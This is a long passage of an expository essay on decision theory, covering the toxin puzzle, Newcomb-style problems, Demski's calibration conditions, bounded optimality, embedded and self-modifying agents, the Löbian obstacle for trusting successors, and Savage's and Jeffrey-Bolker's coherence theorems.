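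UDT's recommendation also depends on what the simulated agent saw, as a commenter on MacAskill's essay noticed. If the simulated agent saw no bomb, an agent who now sees one knows that the predictor made a mistake, and even UDT recommends paying the $100. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, an essay from July 2026, removes the ambiguity by making the boxes transparent and having the predictor predict what the agent would do on seeing the bomb.

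### A million dollars for an intention

In the hitchhiker problem, the driver predicts an act. *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) replaces the act with an intention. A billionaire offers someone $1,000,000 if, at midnight, they intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make them painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If a reliable brain scanner detects the intention, the money arrives in the morning, and they can keep it without drinking the toxin. The contract rules out hypnosis, hired killers, deliberate forgetting and any side agreement that would give them an independent reason to drink.

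Someone who plans to form the intention to drink the toxin and then change their mind does not intend to drink it. Kavka concludes that intentions are only partly under voluntary control, because they are dispositions to act that rest on reasons for acting, and tomorrow there will be no reason to drink. He compares them to beliefs, which people can't adopt at will because evidence limits what they can believe. When there are good reasons to intend something and none to do it, the agent has to give up rational action, rational intention or a true belief about the situation.

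A resolute chooser can answer by comparing whole plans. If a day's illness is as bad as losing $10,000, intending to drink and then drinking is worth $990,000, while a plan without the intention is worth nothing. That seems to give the person a reason to drink, which they needed in order to form the intention. Kavka would reply that the money is already in the bank when the time comes to drink, and that drinking does nothing to bring it about.

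Policy theories are of limited help here because a policy assigns actions to observations and doesn't separately specify intentions. Someone who at midnight sincerely intended to drink, and then reconsidered at noon, would do best, with $1,000,000 and no illness. Kavka suggests that past winners might have drunk the toxin less often than past losers, so drinking may not be evidence of having won. The best policy includes drinking only if the scanner's result depends on what the person will actually do, and then the puzzle becomes another version of Parfit's hitchhiker.

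### Blaming the lack of a rope

Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued in 2004 that perfectly rational agents may need to bind themselves. In one of their examples, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many slices and offers them to Eve one at a time. She likes every slice, but God will expel her from Eden if she eats infinitely many. A single slice can't turn a finite number into an infinite one, so she is better off eating each slice, whatever she does about the others. But if she applies that reasoning to every slice, she will be expelled. If she could bind herself to stop after a thousand, she could eat those and stay in Eden. On their view, Eve's problem is that she cannot bind herself, and a decision rule is not defective because it leads to disaster only for agents with that limitation.

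Christopher Meacham replied in 2010 that this defence has surprising consequences for other debates in decision theory, and he suggested rejecting it. The same defence would protect CDT in the desert. A causal agent there would gladly buy a binding device, so someone could always blame the agent's lack of a device instead of the theory. Under Meacham's own cohesive expected utility theory, agents act as they would have bound themselves to act.

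Both sides agree that Eve would be better off if she could commit herself. They disagree about whether this ability is part of rationality or a separate resource. McClennen holds that being able to stick to a plan is part of being rational. This disagreement affects how to compare theories. It is unfair to stipulate that a CDT agent cannot bind itself and then point out that it would have done better by deciding to follow FDT, because making that decision before the driver's judgement would have been a way of binding itself.

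### Whether one-boxers' riches prove anything

People who take one box in Newcomb's problem are usually richer than people who take both. Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument for FDT is the utility that people achieve by following it. They point out that a parent would be glad to learn that their daughter follows FDT, and they find it strange to call another theory correct if the parent would have to hide its textbook from her.

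Causal theorists reply that one-boxers had better options. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the averages are as follows:

| | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| Winnings overall | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Winnings when the opaque box was full | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Winnings when it was empty | $0 | $1,000 |
| The most they could have taken | $991,000 | $11,000 |

Among people who faced boxes with the same contents, those who took both always got $1,000 more. One-boxers are richer overall because 99% of them found a full box, compared with 1% of two-boxers. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz makes the same reply about the version with transparent boxes, where people can see that they would gain another $1,000 by taking both.

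This reply is right about the act. It doesn't explain why comparisons should hold the contents of the box fixed, when they differ between the two groups precisely because the predictor responds to what sort of chooser each person is. But comparing overall averages isn't always right either. In the *smoking lesion* problem, suppose that 20% of people have a lesion that always causes cancer. 80% of people with the lesion smoke, compared with 20% of everyone else. Smoking is harmless and adds 1 to utility, while cancer subtracts 10. Half of smokers then have the lesion, but only about 6% of non-smokers do:

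Smokers: 1 − 0.5 × 10 = −4

Non-smokers: −0.059 × 10 = −0.59

Non-smokers are better off on average, and a simple application of EDT recommends not smoking. CDT recommends smoking, because smoking adds 1 to utility whether or not the person has the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares agree with CDT here, so they can't rely on average utility alone and have to explain why the difference between the groups counts in Newcomb's problem but not in this one. On their theory, the predictor's model depends on the output of the agent's decision function, but the lesion does not.

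MacAskill doubts there is a sharp line between a lesion and a predictor. Suppose a physical process both makes people more likely to take one box and puts money in the opaque box. This looks like a lesion, so FDT recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose another agent inspects the process and puts in the money. That agent presumably counts as a predictor, so FDT recommends taking one box. But the agent could be very simple, or barely understand what it is doing, and it seems implausible that the rational choice would change abruptly as the process is gradually replaced by a predictor.

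He also thinks the best theory for a daughter to follow depends on the world. If people burned followers of FDT at the stake, he would hope she followed anything else. Yudkowsky and Soares restrict their claim to *fair* problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and outcomes depend only on its behaviour in the problem. MacAskill objects that they can't define this class exactly.

### Putting an agent into a problem

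In a comment on MacAskill's essay, Demski wrote that nobody should state a decision problem without a well-specified way to put agents into it, which he called the problem's *construction*. The construction supplies the probabilities for judging a policy. In Bomb, it includes all the cases in which the predictor leaves the left box empty, and taking the left box is optimal by those probabilities. MacAskill had objected that judging by a prior would make someone order avocado after discovering that they prefer hummus. Demski replied that the best policy by the prior is to order whichever one turns out to taste better.

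In 2026 Demski developed this idea into an argument against the claim that the theories answer different questions. He distinguishes three stances towards decision theory. On the *advice stance*, it is the study of good advice for someone facing a choice. On the *design stance*, it is the design of decision procedures that choose well. On the *naturalist stance*, it aims to explain agency found in the world, such as in animals. These stances roughly match Wyeth's levels, but Demski sees them as three perspectives on a single field, with the naturalist one descriptive, while Wyeth treats action, policy and agent theory as separate fields, all prescriptive.

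An adviser starts from a single decision point. Demski thinks that this leaves out too much. He instead defines

- a *decision procedure* as a function from decision points to actions, possibly with some randomness;
- a *decision problem* as a function, also possibly random, from decision procedures to worlds.

A decision problem can run the procedure at any number of decision points, including ones the agent never reaches, but has no access to the procedure's code. This corresponds to what Wyeth calls policy theory. In transparent Newcomb, for instance, the problem is a function that first runs the procedure with a full box, fills the real box or leaves it empty depending on the output, then runs the procedure again with the real box. Anyone can insert CDT or UDT into this function and see what happens.

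The definition also lets us check whether the agent's beliefs are true of the worlds that result. Demski calls a problem *calibrated* for a procedure if they are. He thinks it unfair to criticise a procedure for choosing badly when it was misinformed. He proposes two versions of calibration. Under *observation calibration*, each time the problem runs the procedure with an observation o, the agent's probabilities must equal the true probabilities given o. This requirement does not apply if o never actually occurs.

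Transparent Newcomb is observation-calibrated for CDT. With a 99% accurate predictor, a CDT agent sees a full box in 1% of cases and correctly believes that the million is there. The problem is also observation-calibrated for UDT, so it is fair to compare their average winnings, which are $11,000 for CDT and $990,010 for UDT.

The smoking lesion is different. CDT always recommends smoking, so if everyone follows CDT, everyone smokes. Only 20% of smokers then have the lesion, not the 50% that the agent believes. A CDT agent that knows how it chooses must either reject the statistics or conclude that they don't apply to it. Changing the decision procedure doesn't help, because any procedure will make people with and without the lesion smoke at the same rate if they start with the same beliefs, preferences and options, and the correlation will disappear.

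One reader of Demski's argument had the opposite intuition about the two problems. The correlation in the smoking lesion is imperfect, so perhaps the lesion causes an urge that people can resist. With a perfect predictor, seeing a full box and taking both is impossible, so perhaps it shouldn't count as an option. The point about the urge doesn't save the smoking lesion problem in its usual form, because if the agent can feel the urge, the choice itself provides no more evidence about the lesion. This is the *tickle defence* of EDT, the same kind of argument that Ellery Eells applied to Newcomb's problem. The point about the perfect predictor is better, but it no longer applies if the predictor has even a tiny error rate.

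### Lewis's partly rational agents

David Lewis anticipated part of this argument in 1981. He granted that the tickle defence shows that no Newcomb problem can arise for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes knowing one's own mind. But he denied that decision theory should apply only to such agents, since we can reasonably ask what a partly rational person should choose and whether their methods will lead them to choose correctly.

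Demski sees this as an example of the advice stance. Someone giving advice has to take people as they are, whereas a designer has no reason to build agents with poor self-knowledge. He also thinks that even agents with poor introspection should learn over time how they behave, and that this is enough for the tickle defence.

Lewis's reply still limits what Demski's argument can show. A real smoker who reads about the lesion hasn't followed CDT all their life, and the statistics may describe them well. *Embedded vs. External Decision Problems* makes a similar point by distinguishing agents inside a problem from an evaluator outside it. It is inconsistent to suppose that everyone in the smoking lesion follows EDT, but someone outside the problem can use EDT to evaluate people who don't. The statistics are least reliable for those who take the resulting advice, because they are no longer typical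 of the population once they choose because of a theory and not because of the lesion.

### Calibrated beliefs and imaginary boxes

Demski's other condition, *subjective-state calibration*, puts stricter limits on what predictors can do. It requires a given set of beliefs to match what is true across all the cases, including imaginary ones, in which the problem runs the procedure with those beliefs.

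By this standard, transparent Newcomb isn't calibrated for CDT. The predictor always runs the procedure with the belief that the large box is full, but for a CDT agent the box is full only 1% of the time. To fix this, the predictor has to imagine an agent that sees what appears to be a full box but knows it may itself be imaginary. A CDT agent would then think there was only a 1% chance that the million was there. It could also reason that, if it is imaginary, its choice determines whether the predictor fills the box. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer take this approach, treating a prediction as another visit to the same decision point.

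Observation calibration therefore favours UDT, and subjective-state calibration favours theories that condition on what the agent observes. Demski prefers observation calibration because it seems to allow more problems. Under weak conditions, any change of belief can be described as Bayesian conditioning in a larger space of possibilities, so almost every problem that meets subjective-state calibration can be made to meet observation calibration too. The reverse translation seems to require restricting what predictors can do, though he could imagine concluding that the two conditions are equally general. Subjective-state calibration is also awkward because a problem may stop being calibrated if a predictor imagines the agent somewhere and does nothing with the result.

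If one accepts observation calibration and judges procedures by their average results, then UDT is optimal. Demski concludes that the answer no longer depends on which question one is asking. He concedes that UDT gives the best procedure for each problem but not one procedure for all of them, because the agent must bring its own prior, whereas CDT and EDT need only the beliefs the agent has when it chooses. For EDT, calibrated self-knowledge also brings back the problem of evaluating actions with probability zero. Demski prefers to fix this by assuming that the agent takes every action with some tiny probability. He also accepts that real agents are often miscalibrated and that Bayesian updating doesn't guarantee improvement, so a better theory would replace calibration with results about learning.

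Someone who judges procedures and acts separately can accept these definitions and still reject the conclusion. Demski has described a better way to compare decision procedures, but MacAskill never denied that a procedure that leads the traveller to pay could do better than one that doesn't. To show that the traveller acts rationally by paying, Demski needs a principle that connects the best procedure to the rationality of each act. Gauthier needed such a principle too, and Parfit aimed his objections at it.

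### Decisions that work against each other

Demski's candidate comes from the naturalist stance. He argues that something is an agent because its many parts serve shared purposes. A shark's skin helps it glide through water, and a chinchilla's teeth suit the grass it eats. An agent's decisions should fit together in the same way, so good advice shouldn't set one against another. If the best policy consists of acts that are each irrational, the advice for each act works against the purpose of the whole.

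One way to make this precise is *Pareto optimality*. A procedure fails this test if another procedure would be better by the agent's preferences at one decision point and no worse by its preferences at any other. Suppose a predictor tosses a fair coin and asks the agent for $100 whichever way it lands. The agent also gets $10,000 if the predictor foresaw that it would have paid had the coin landed the other way. A CDT agent refuses after both heads and tails, because paying now doesn't affect the reward, and it ends up with nothing. An agent that pays after both gets $9,900 whichever way the coin lands. Each of the CDT agent's refusals loses it the reward it would get if the coin landed the other way, so it would prefer the procedure of always paying even after seeing the coin.

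Ordinary counterfactual mugging doesn't meet this condition. Paying on tails benefits the agent only if the coin lands heads, so an agent who has seen tails and cares only about the actual world is worse off for paying. Similarly, once the hitchhiker has reached town, paying is a pure loss. Pareto optimality rules out plans that are worse from every point of view, but it doesn't settle either case.

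Demski suggests a more flexible approach that treats some uncertainty about the world as uncertainty about what to care about. An agent that is sure of its values before it observes anything will follow UDT, while one that treats every fact it learns as changing what matters will act on each observation, as CDT and EDT do. An agent between these extremes could treat the coin toss as part of its moral uncertainty and decide that it wants utility only in the world it is actually in. It may then keep its $100 without any conflict between its decisions. Demski says he hasn't fully worked this out, but the approach allows some of the behaviour he set out to criticise. Whether the best policy makes an act rational would then depend partly on how much the agent cares about what would have happened if the coin had landed the other way.

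## Choosing which agent to build

UDT ranks policies as if every policy were available. In practice, someone has to build a machine to carry out the policy, and any particular machine can carry out only some policies. A chess computer that always found the best move within its time limit would have an excellent policy, but nobody can write that program.

### The best program for a machine

In 1995 Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, proposed a standard that takes the machine as given. A machine M runs a program l one time step after another, and at each step the agent does something, even if it only waits while it is still thinking. Together, M and l determine a policy, delays included. The *bounded-optimal* program is the one, among all those that M can run, with the highest value of

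EU(l) = Σ_E p(E) · V(l, M, E)

Here p(E) is the probability of environment E, and V(l, M, E) is the utility of everything that happens when M runs l in E.

Suppose a machine can run either of two programs. An exact planner takes 10 steps and earns a score of 100, while a rule of thumb takes 3 steps and earns 60. An answer that arrives after step 5 is worth nothing.

| Program | Original machine | Machine twice as fast |
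|---|---|---|
| Exact planner | 0 (finishes at step 10) | 100 (finishes at step 5) |
| Rule of thumb | 60 (finishes at step 3) | 60 (finishes at step 1.5) |

The rule of thumb is the better program for the original machine, and the planner is better for the faster one. If there were no deadline but each step subtracted c points, the planner would be worth 100 − 10c and the rule of thumb 60 − 3c, so the planner would be better whenever c was below about 5.7.

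If the deadline is uncertain, it can pay to run both. Suppose that it is equally likely to fall at any time between 0 and 20 steps, and that the agent gives the best answer it has when time runs out. On the original machine, the options are worth

Planner alone: 0.5 × 100 = 50

Rule of thumb alone: 0.85 × 60 = 51

Rule of thumb, then planner: 0.5 × 60 + 0.35 × 100 = 65

Russell and Subramanian tested such sequences in a simulated mail sorter, which has to read each address before the next letter arrives. It could use any of forty neural networks, and the slower ones were more accurate. At about six letters a minute, the best sequence of networks did about 7% better than the best single network, with no extra hardware. The sequence's advantage grew as the letters arrived less regularly.

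One could instead ask the agent to find the best combination of thinking and acting for each decision. I. J. Good called this *type II rationality*. But deciding how long to think also takes time, and it may be harder than the original decision. Bounded optimality avoids this regress because a designer chooses the program once, for all the decisions it will face. The definition leaves out the designer's own thinking, though, and finding the best program can be very hard.

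Limits on a machine can also change how agents treat each other. If two unlimited players know how many rounds of the prisoner's dilemma they will play, the only equilibrium is for both to defect in every round. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Abraham Neyman about players that are machines with a limited number of internal states. If that number is less than exponential in the number of rounds, there is an equilibrium in which they mostly cooperate.

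A bounded-optimal agent need not use Bayesian reasoning internally. The probabilities p(E) and the utilities define the designer's problem, but the agent's program may represent neither. Russell and Subramanian expect the details of the best designs to be "rather arcane".

### Removing the wall in stages

In Russell and Subramanian's definition, the environment can make a slow agent miss its deadline but cannot damage the machine or alter the program. The greenhouse controller under the leaking roof therefore falls outside the definition. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, remove the agent's protection from its environment in stages, starting from Shane Legg's measure of intelligence, on which AIXI scores highest.

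| Stage | What computes the agent | What the environment can alter |
|---|---|---|
| Legg's measure | An unlimited computer outside the environment | What the agent observes |
| Bounded, self-modifying agent | An outside computer with fixed time and memory | What the agent observes |
| Space-embedded agent | An unlimited computer outside the environment | The agent's code and memory |
| Space-time-embedded agent | The environment itself | Anything about the agent |

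AIXI would compute forever without taking any action, so the second stage adds Russell and Subramanian's limits and lets the agent rewrite its own code. In the third stage, the agent proposes its next code and the environment returns the code the agent will actually have, which a programmer may have improved or a leak may have corrupted. Observations no longer need a separate channel, because the environment can write them directly into the agent's memory.

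At the last stage, the environment also does the agent's computing, so it determines how much thinking the agent can do. Let πₜ be the agent's complete state at time t. The best design is the initial state π₁, no longer than a fixed number of bits, with the highest value V(π₁), where

V(π₁…πₜ) = Σ ρ(πₜ₊₁ | π₁…πₜ) · [γₜ₊₁ · u(π₁…πₜ₊₁) + V(π₁…πₜ₊₁)]

The sum is over possible next states. The distribution ρ describes how the world works, u is the utility of the history so far, and the weights γ, which add up to one, determine how much each time step counts. For the greenhouse controller, π₁ would include the contents of its memory when the owner switches it on, and ρ would include the weather, the leak and the wiring.

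The formula has no term for an action. Once the owner has set π₁, everything else follows from ρ, so Orseau and Ring conclude that only the programmers make a genuine choice. Their example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The designer sets the cells in a small square, which include a pattern called the agent's "heart", and utility is 1 as long as the heart survives. Other patterns may drift in and destroy it. The best initial square might contain something that detects and avoids them, but nothing in it has to represent the utility function. After a few steps, the agent may have no clear boundary with its surroundings.

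An embedded agent that calculates the effects of its actions must take that calculation into account too. Orseau and Ring avoid this problem by evaluating each initial state from outside. The chosen agent can then reason about itself as much or as little as is useful. But applying the formula requires knowing ρ, and Orseau and Ring admit that we largely don't. The programmers are also part of the world that ρ describes, so they cannot take the outside view the formula assumes.

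### A judge who reads the code

If environments can read an agent's code, no design does best in all of them. For any type of agent, there could be a judge who inspects every agent and destroys only those of that type, so every design fails in some environment where others survive. Orseau and Ring make the same point with an environment that always gives a reward of 0 to one particular agent and 1 to all others.

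Averaging over judges doesn't settle which design is best. If there are ten designs and ten equally likely judges, each of whom destroys a different design, every design survives with probability 0.9. If one judge is more likely than the others, the design that judge destroys is the least likely to survive, however well it reasons.

The judge could not exist in Russell and Subramanian's framework, where the environment receives only the agent's actions, so two programs that always act alike have the same value. Without that restriction, a theorist has to assume something similar. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) calls a problem *fair* if success depends only on how rational the agent is. Punishing agents for walking east is fair, since they can walk another way, but punishing them for being written in C++ is unfair. The paper's formal version requires two policies to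 have the same expected utility whenever they lead to the same outward behaviour. Newcomb's problem meets this condition because the predictor penalises taking both boxes, whatever reasoning leads to it.

The restriction is meant to ensure that when an agent loses, its choices are at fault. An agent destroyed for its programming language could not have saved itself by choosing differently. The restriction doesn't make any one agent best on every fair problem, because one fair problem can reward walking east and another walking west, and the agent still has to know or learn which one it faces.

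Fairness also excludes many of the differences between designs. The three greenhouse controllers had the same policy, but one used 50 cents of electricity a night and another sat under a leak. If only outward behaviour mattered, all three would be worth the same, and choosing a design would again mean choosing a policy. Bounded optimality still takes some differences between designs into account, because a slow program acts late and its delays are part of its policy. But the cost of a program's electricity doesn't affect its value unless it affects what the agent does.

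### What a causal agent would build

An agent may also be in the designer's position, choosing its own successor or rewriting itself. Suppose that a CDT agent is about to build a successor that will face Newcomb's problem twice, with different predictors who are each right 99% of the time. One will examine the successor after it is built. The other has already predicted what the successor will do and has filled or left empty the opaque box accordingly. Let p be the builder's credence that this earlier box is full. The builder values the possible successors as follows:

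| Successor | Prediction made after the building | Prediction made before the building |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes one box | $990,000 | $1,000,000p |
| Always takes both | $11,000 | $1,000,000p + $1,000 |
| Takes one box only if the prediction came after the building | $990,000 | $1,000,000p + $1,000 |

The builder's choice affects the later prediction but not the earlier one, so the third design is best whatever p is. It beats the first by $1,000 and the second by $979,000. The same reasoning applies to other predictors and to twins, so a CDT agent builds a successor that cooperates when the prediction is made after the successor is built, but not when it is made before.

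If the earlier predictor foresaw which successor the agent would build, the third design wins an average total of about $1,001,000 across both problems, while a design that always takes one box wins $1,980,000. The CDT builder can work this out and still choose the third design, because it can no longer affect what is in the earlier box. An evidential builder that treats its choice of successor as evidence about the earlier prediction would build the design that always takes one box.

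Demski and colleagues regard a decision theory as in some sense inconsistent if it recommends switching to another one, and they think CDT fails in this way in Newcomb's problem. A causal theorist can reply, as MacAskill does about dispositions, that building the successor is rational even though its later one-boxing is irrational. The argument also gives UDT only limited support, because the causal agent builds a successor for which the date of its own construction matters, rather than a UDT agent. That date seems important only from the builder's position.

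### Trusting a successor that reasons equally well

An agent that endorses its own decision theory may still be unable to show that a successor using the same theory will behave well. If the agent could work out in advance everything its successor would do, the successor would have no thinking left to do. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) therefore proposed the *Vingean Principle*, which requires an agent to base its trust in a successor on general facts about how the successor reasons, without predicting each decision.

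They studied agents that act only on what they can prove. In this setting, as LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* explains, trusting a successor means being able to prove that its conclusions will be true. Let T be the agent's system of axioms, and suppose that the agent does something only if T proves it safe. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule, and it would like to argue as follows:

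1. The successor will do something only if T proves it safe.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. So whatever the successor does will be safe.

The agent can't prove the second step, a problem known as the *Löbian obstacle*. By *Löb's theorem*, T can prove "if T proves S, then S is true" only when T already proves S. If T could prove that conditional for every S, it would therefore prove every S, including 0 = 1. The agent can still approve a particular action by proving that the action is safe, but then it is doing the successor's reasoning itself.

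An agent can trust a successor with weaker axioms. Suppose T₁ consists of the axioms T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ adds the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An agent that reasons in T₁₀ can trust a successor that reasons in T₉, which can trust one that reasons in T₈. The tenth successor reasons in T₀, so it can't trust a successor of its own in this way.

Letting agents trust their successors too freely leads to the opposite problem. Suppose an agent has to press a button once, on any day it likes. Today's version concludes that tomorrow's version will make sure the button gets pressed, so it does nothing. Every later version reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses the button. This is the *procrastination paradox*. Fallenstein and Soares showed that, in one logical model, naive approaches to embedded, self-modifying agents run into one problem or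 the other, according to *New paper* (2014), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

Demski and colleagues approach the problem using probability, because Stuart Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to probabilistic reasoning. They say a property of an agent *tiles* if the agent has no motive to change it over time, like a pattern that repeats across a floor. They hope eventually to show that an AI system would keep its safeguards, but so far they offer only mathematical sketches about abstract agents.

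For each self-modifying action, they imagine a lookalike that modifies nothing. If a robot could rewire itself with a soldering iron, for example, it could also just pretend to. Any policy that includes self-modification then has a counterpart that behaves identically from the start without modifying anything. In a fair problem, the two have the same expected utility, so UDT 1.1, which chooses a whole policy at once, never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because the agent makes a single choice for all situations, so it has no later decision to trust.

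UDT 1.0 chooses its response to each observation separately, so it can have good reason to distrust itself. It may make the worse choice now because it expects to make the same choice on another occasion, just as the copies could get stuck on "always B" when "always A" was worth twice as much. It would gain more by making the better choice now and modifying itself to make that choice on the other occasion too.

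To rule out such cases, Demski and colleagues first assume that if another policy is at least as good as the agent's own overall, each of that policy's actions also looks at least as good to the agent. If this assumption and fairness both hold, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers to modify itself. But they point out that this amounts to assuming that the agent already believes its own decisions are good.

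They then try a weaker assumption, *faith in joint argmax*. Roughly, the agent expects that leaving its other response to be whatever turns out best will do at least as well as specifying that response now. This comes closer to the Vingean Principle because the agent need not know what the best response will be, though it must still trust its later self to find it. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* allows for errors and finds that any error in identifying the later choice carries over in full to the final result. To eliminate the incentive to self-modify, the agent would have to reduce these errors to zero as it learns.

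Even then, fairness rules out some good reasons for an agent to modify itself. The greenhouse controller that recalculates the probabilities every evening could save 50 cents a night by storing the answers in a table. Its outward behaviour would stay the same, so the change has no value under a theorem that assumes fairness.

### Wyeth's tests of a useful theory

Wyeth doubts that work on whole designs will help anyone build an intelligent machine, and he bases this doubt on three standards for a useful theory. First, its results shouldn't depend on arbitrary details of its definitions. Turing machines, the usual abstract model of a computer, meet this standard very well, since changing the number of symbols on the tape doesn't change which functions they can compute. Second, an agent should be able to learn whatever the theory leaves open, as when Bayesians with different priors come to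 agree as evidence accumulates, which they often do. Third, the theory should have a *continuous relaxation*, a smooth version of its problem that a computer can solve through many small improvements. Wyeth notes that modern machine learning relies almost entirely on such methods.

Wyeth thinks that learning from experience can partly make up for a theory's fragile definitions, and that a continuous relaxation may provide a way to learn. He judges that action theory does fairly well, particularly for prediction, but that agent theory fails all three standards. The best initial bits in the Game of Life would probably look nothing like the best ones for another kind of computer, and the agent that is strongest on average over many universes might not work in ours. Evolving programs inside a physics simulator approximates agent theory, but no simulator matches the world exactly, and Wyeth thinks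 such methods have fallen well behind. He expects agent theory to serve mainly as an extreme reference point, and doubts that even superintelligent machines would derive many important theorems from it.

Russell and Subramanian anticipated some of these objections. To make their theory more robust, they define a program as *asymptotically bounded-optimal* if, for some fixed factor k, it does at least as well on a machine k times faster as any other program does on the original machine. In the example with a deadline at step 5, the rule of thumb qualifies with k = 1 and the planner with k = 2. The definition therefore no longer depends on the machine's exact speed, but it also doesn't distinguish between the two programs. It is more demanding when problems can grow without limit, because no fixed increase in speed lets a program whose running time grows exponentially keep up with one whose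 running time grows in proportion to the size of the problem.

They also describe a program that doesn't need to know the deadline. It runs the best program for a deadline of 1 unit of time, then the best for 2, 4, 8 and so on. On a machine four times as fast, it always has an answer at least as good as that of a program tailored to the actual deadline. Repeating earlier work and rounding up to the next deadline each at most double the time needed. But this doesn't show that very different kinds of machine would have the same best design, which was Wyeth's main concern.

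A designer can also learn a set of decision procedures from experience, at least in simple cases. Suppose that each procedure scores at most 2 points less than the best one with the same running time, and that the designer's estimates of their scores are off by at most 1 point. Russell and Subramanian's theorem then implies that the resulting program is within 4 points of the optimum. However, the learning takes place outside the agent and requires that the environment not change. Russell and Subramanian acknowledge that an agent that does its own learning may have no stable best design and might have to keep rewriting itself.

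There are also ways to make the choice of a program continuous. Ortega (2010), in *A Unified Framework for Resource-Bounded Autonomous Agents Interacting with Unknown Environments*, measures an agent's resources as information and subtracts their cost from expected utility. In a simple version of this idea, the designer starts with probabilities P₀(l) of using each program and chooses new ones to maximise

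Σₗ P(l) · EU(l) − α · Σₗ P(l) · ln(P(l) / P₀(l))

The second term penalizes moving away from the starting probabilities, and α is the penalty per unit of information. The solution makes P(l) proportional to P₀(l) · exp(EU(l)/α). In the example with an uncertain deadline, if the sequence worth 65 and the rule of thumb worth 51 start out equally likely, the sequence gets a probability of 0.80 when α is 10 and 0.94 when α is 5. As α approaches zero, this probability approaches one, as bounded optimality requires. Small changes in the probabilities now make small differences to the score, which satisfies Wyeth's third standard, but there may still be far too many programs to consider.

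Wyeth also wrote that general agent theories such as Orseau and Ring's don't seem to have inspired any algorithms. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, a 2026 conference paper by Wang, Piękos and colleagues, offers a partial counterexample. Their system builds a family tree of coding agents that edit their own code. They found that the agents with the best test scores don't always have the most potential for further improvement, so they judge an agent by how well its descendants do. They present this as an approximation of the *Gödel machine*, an optimal self-improving machine that rewrites its own code when it can prove that doing so would help. Their system is a working search over whole designs, and it chooses which agent to modify next without a continuous relaxation. But Orseau and Ring had criticised the Gödel machine for being unable to predict that its surroundings might alter its code, so the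 Gödel machine's influence on this system is not evidence that their own formula is useful.

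## What Bayesian coherence arguments establish about agents

So far, every comparison of actions, policies or designs has taken probabilities and utilities as given. Decision theorists defend this starting point with *coherence arguments*, which begin with conditions on preferences or bets that seem hard to reject, and conclude that an agent who meets them has probabilities and utilities, or at least acts as if it did. These arguments rest on different assumptions, and they don't all apply at the same level.

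### Savage's states and acts

Leonard Savage published the best-known argument in 1954. He described a choice in terms of *states* of the world, *consequences* and *acts*, where an act is any function from states to consequences. The agent's preferences between acts must be complete, so that it can compare any two of them, and transitive. They must also satisfy the *sure-thing principle*: if two acts have the same consequences in some states, what happens in those states makes no difference to which act the agent prefers. From these and some more technical axioms, Savage proved that there is exactly one probability distribution P, and a utility function u that is unique apart from its zero point and unit, such that the agent prefers f to g exactly when

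Σₛ P(s) · u(f(s)) > Σₛ P(s) · u(g(s))

Some of the axioms are easier to defend than others. The usual defence of transitivity is the *money pump*. An agent that will swap A for B and B for C, and then pay a dollar to swap C for A, ends up with what it started with and a dollar less. Completeness has no comparable defence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many philosophers don't think rationality requires it, and that most decision theorists settle for Jeffrey's weaker requirement that an agent could fill the gaps in its preferences without violating the other axioms. The usual choices in Allais's problem violate the sure-thing principle, and some theories of agency reject it.

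Savage's agent also has to rank acts that could never exist. In the greenhouse, the sky and the frost give four states, and an act assigns each state a cost of $0, $20 or $100, so there are 3⁴ = 81 acts. The owner can carry out only four of them, the four policies. One of the other 77 kills $100 worth of seedlings on exactly the nights without frost. *Subjective naturalism in decision theory*, an essay on LessWrong, objects that a theory shouldn't force an agent to have preferences about things it considers impossible.

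The uniqueness of P also depends on the assumption that a consequence is worth the same in every state. Bruinsma, Foong and Turner, in *What Keeps a Bayesian Awake At Night?*, give health insurance as a case where this fails, because money may be worth more or less to someone who is ill. Suppose Ann thinks she has a 1/2 chance of falling ill and that money would be worth twice as much to her then. Bob thinks his chance is 2/3 and values money equally either way. Both give a dollar when ill twice the weight of a dollar when healthy, so they will make the same choices about insurance, and those choices alone don't reveal who thinks illness is more likely.

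Since the owner's four policies are all acts in Savage's sense, the theorem applies to policies as well as to single actions, and it gives no reason to prefer one over the other. But it doesn't cover problems like the absent-minded driver's, where the state depends on the agent's choice.

### Actions as propositions

Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker dropped the division between states and acts in the 1960s. In their framework, an agent has preferences between propositions, and "I run the heater tonight" is a proposition just like "there is a frost tonight". The main axiom is *averaging*. If an agent prefers a frostless night to a frosty one, it must rank "frost or no frost" somewhere in between. Given this and several other axioms, Bolker proved that there is a probability measure P and an additive measure of value v such that the agent ranks each proposition A by

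U(A) = v(A) / P(A)

Here v(A) is the total value that the possibilities in A contribute, and dividing it by P(A) gives an average. The agent can have beliefs about itself, and it doesn't have to rank anything it considers impossible. For these reasons, *Subjective naturalism in decision theory* recommends the framework for agents that are part of the world they reason about.

The price is that preferences no longer determine a single probability distribution. Suppose that the owner's utilities average zero overall, with frost at −0.6 and no frost at 0.2, and that all utilities lie between −1 and 1. Adding half of v to P gives a new probability measure, and dividing v by it gives new utilities:

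| | P | v | U | New P | New U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frost | 0.25 | −0.15 | −0.60 | 0.175 | −0.86 |
| No frost | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.825 | 0.18 |

The same change doesn't alter the order of any pair of propositions, so the owner's preferences fit a 25% chance of frost and a 17.5% chance equally well. If utilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit, any such change would make some probabilities negative, so P is unique.

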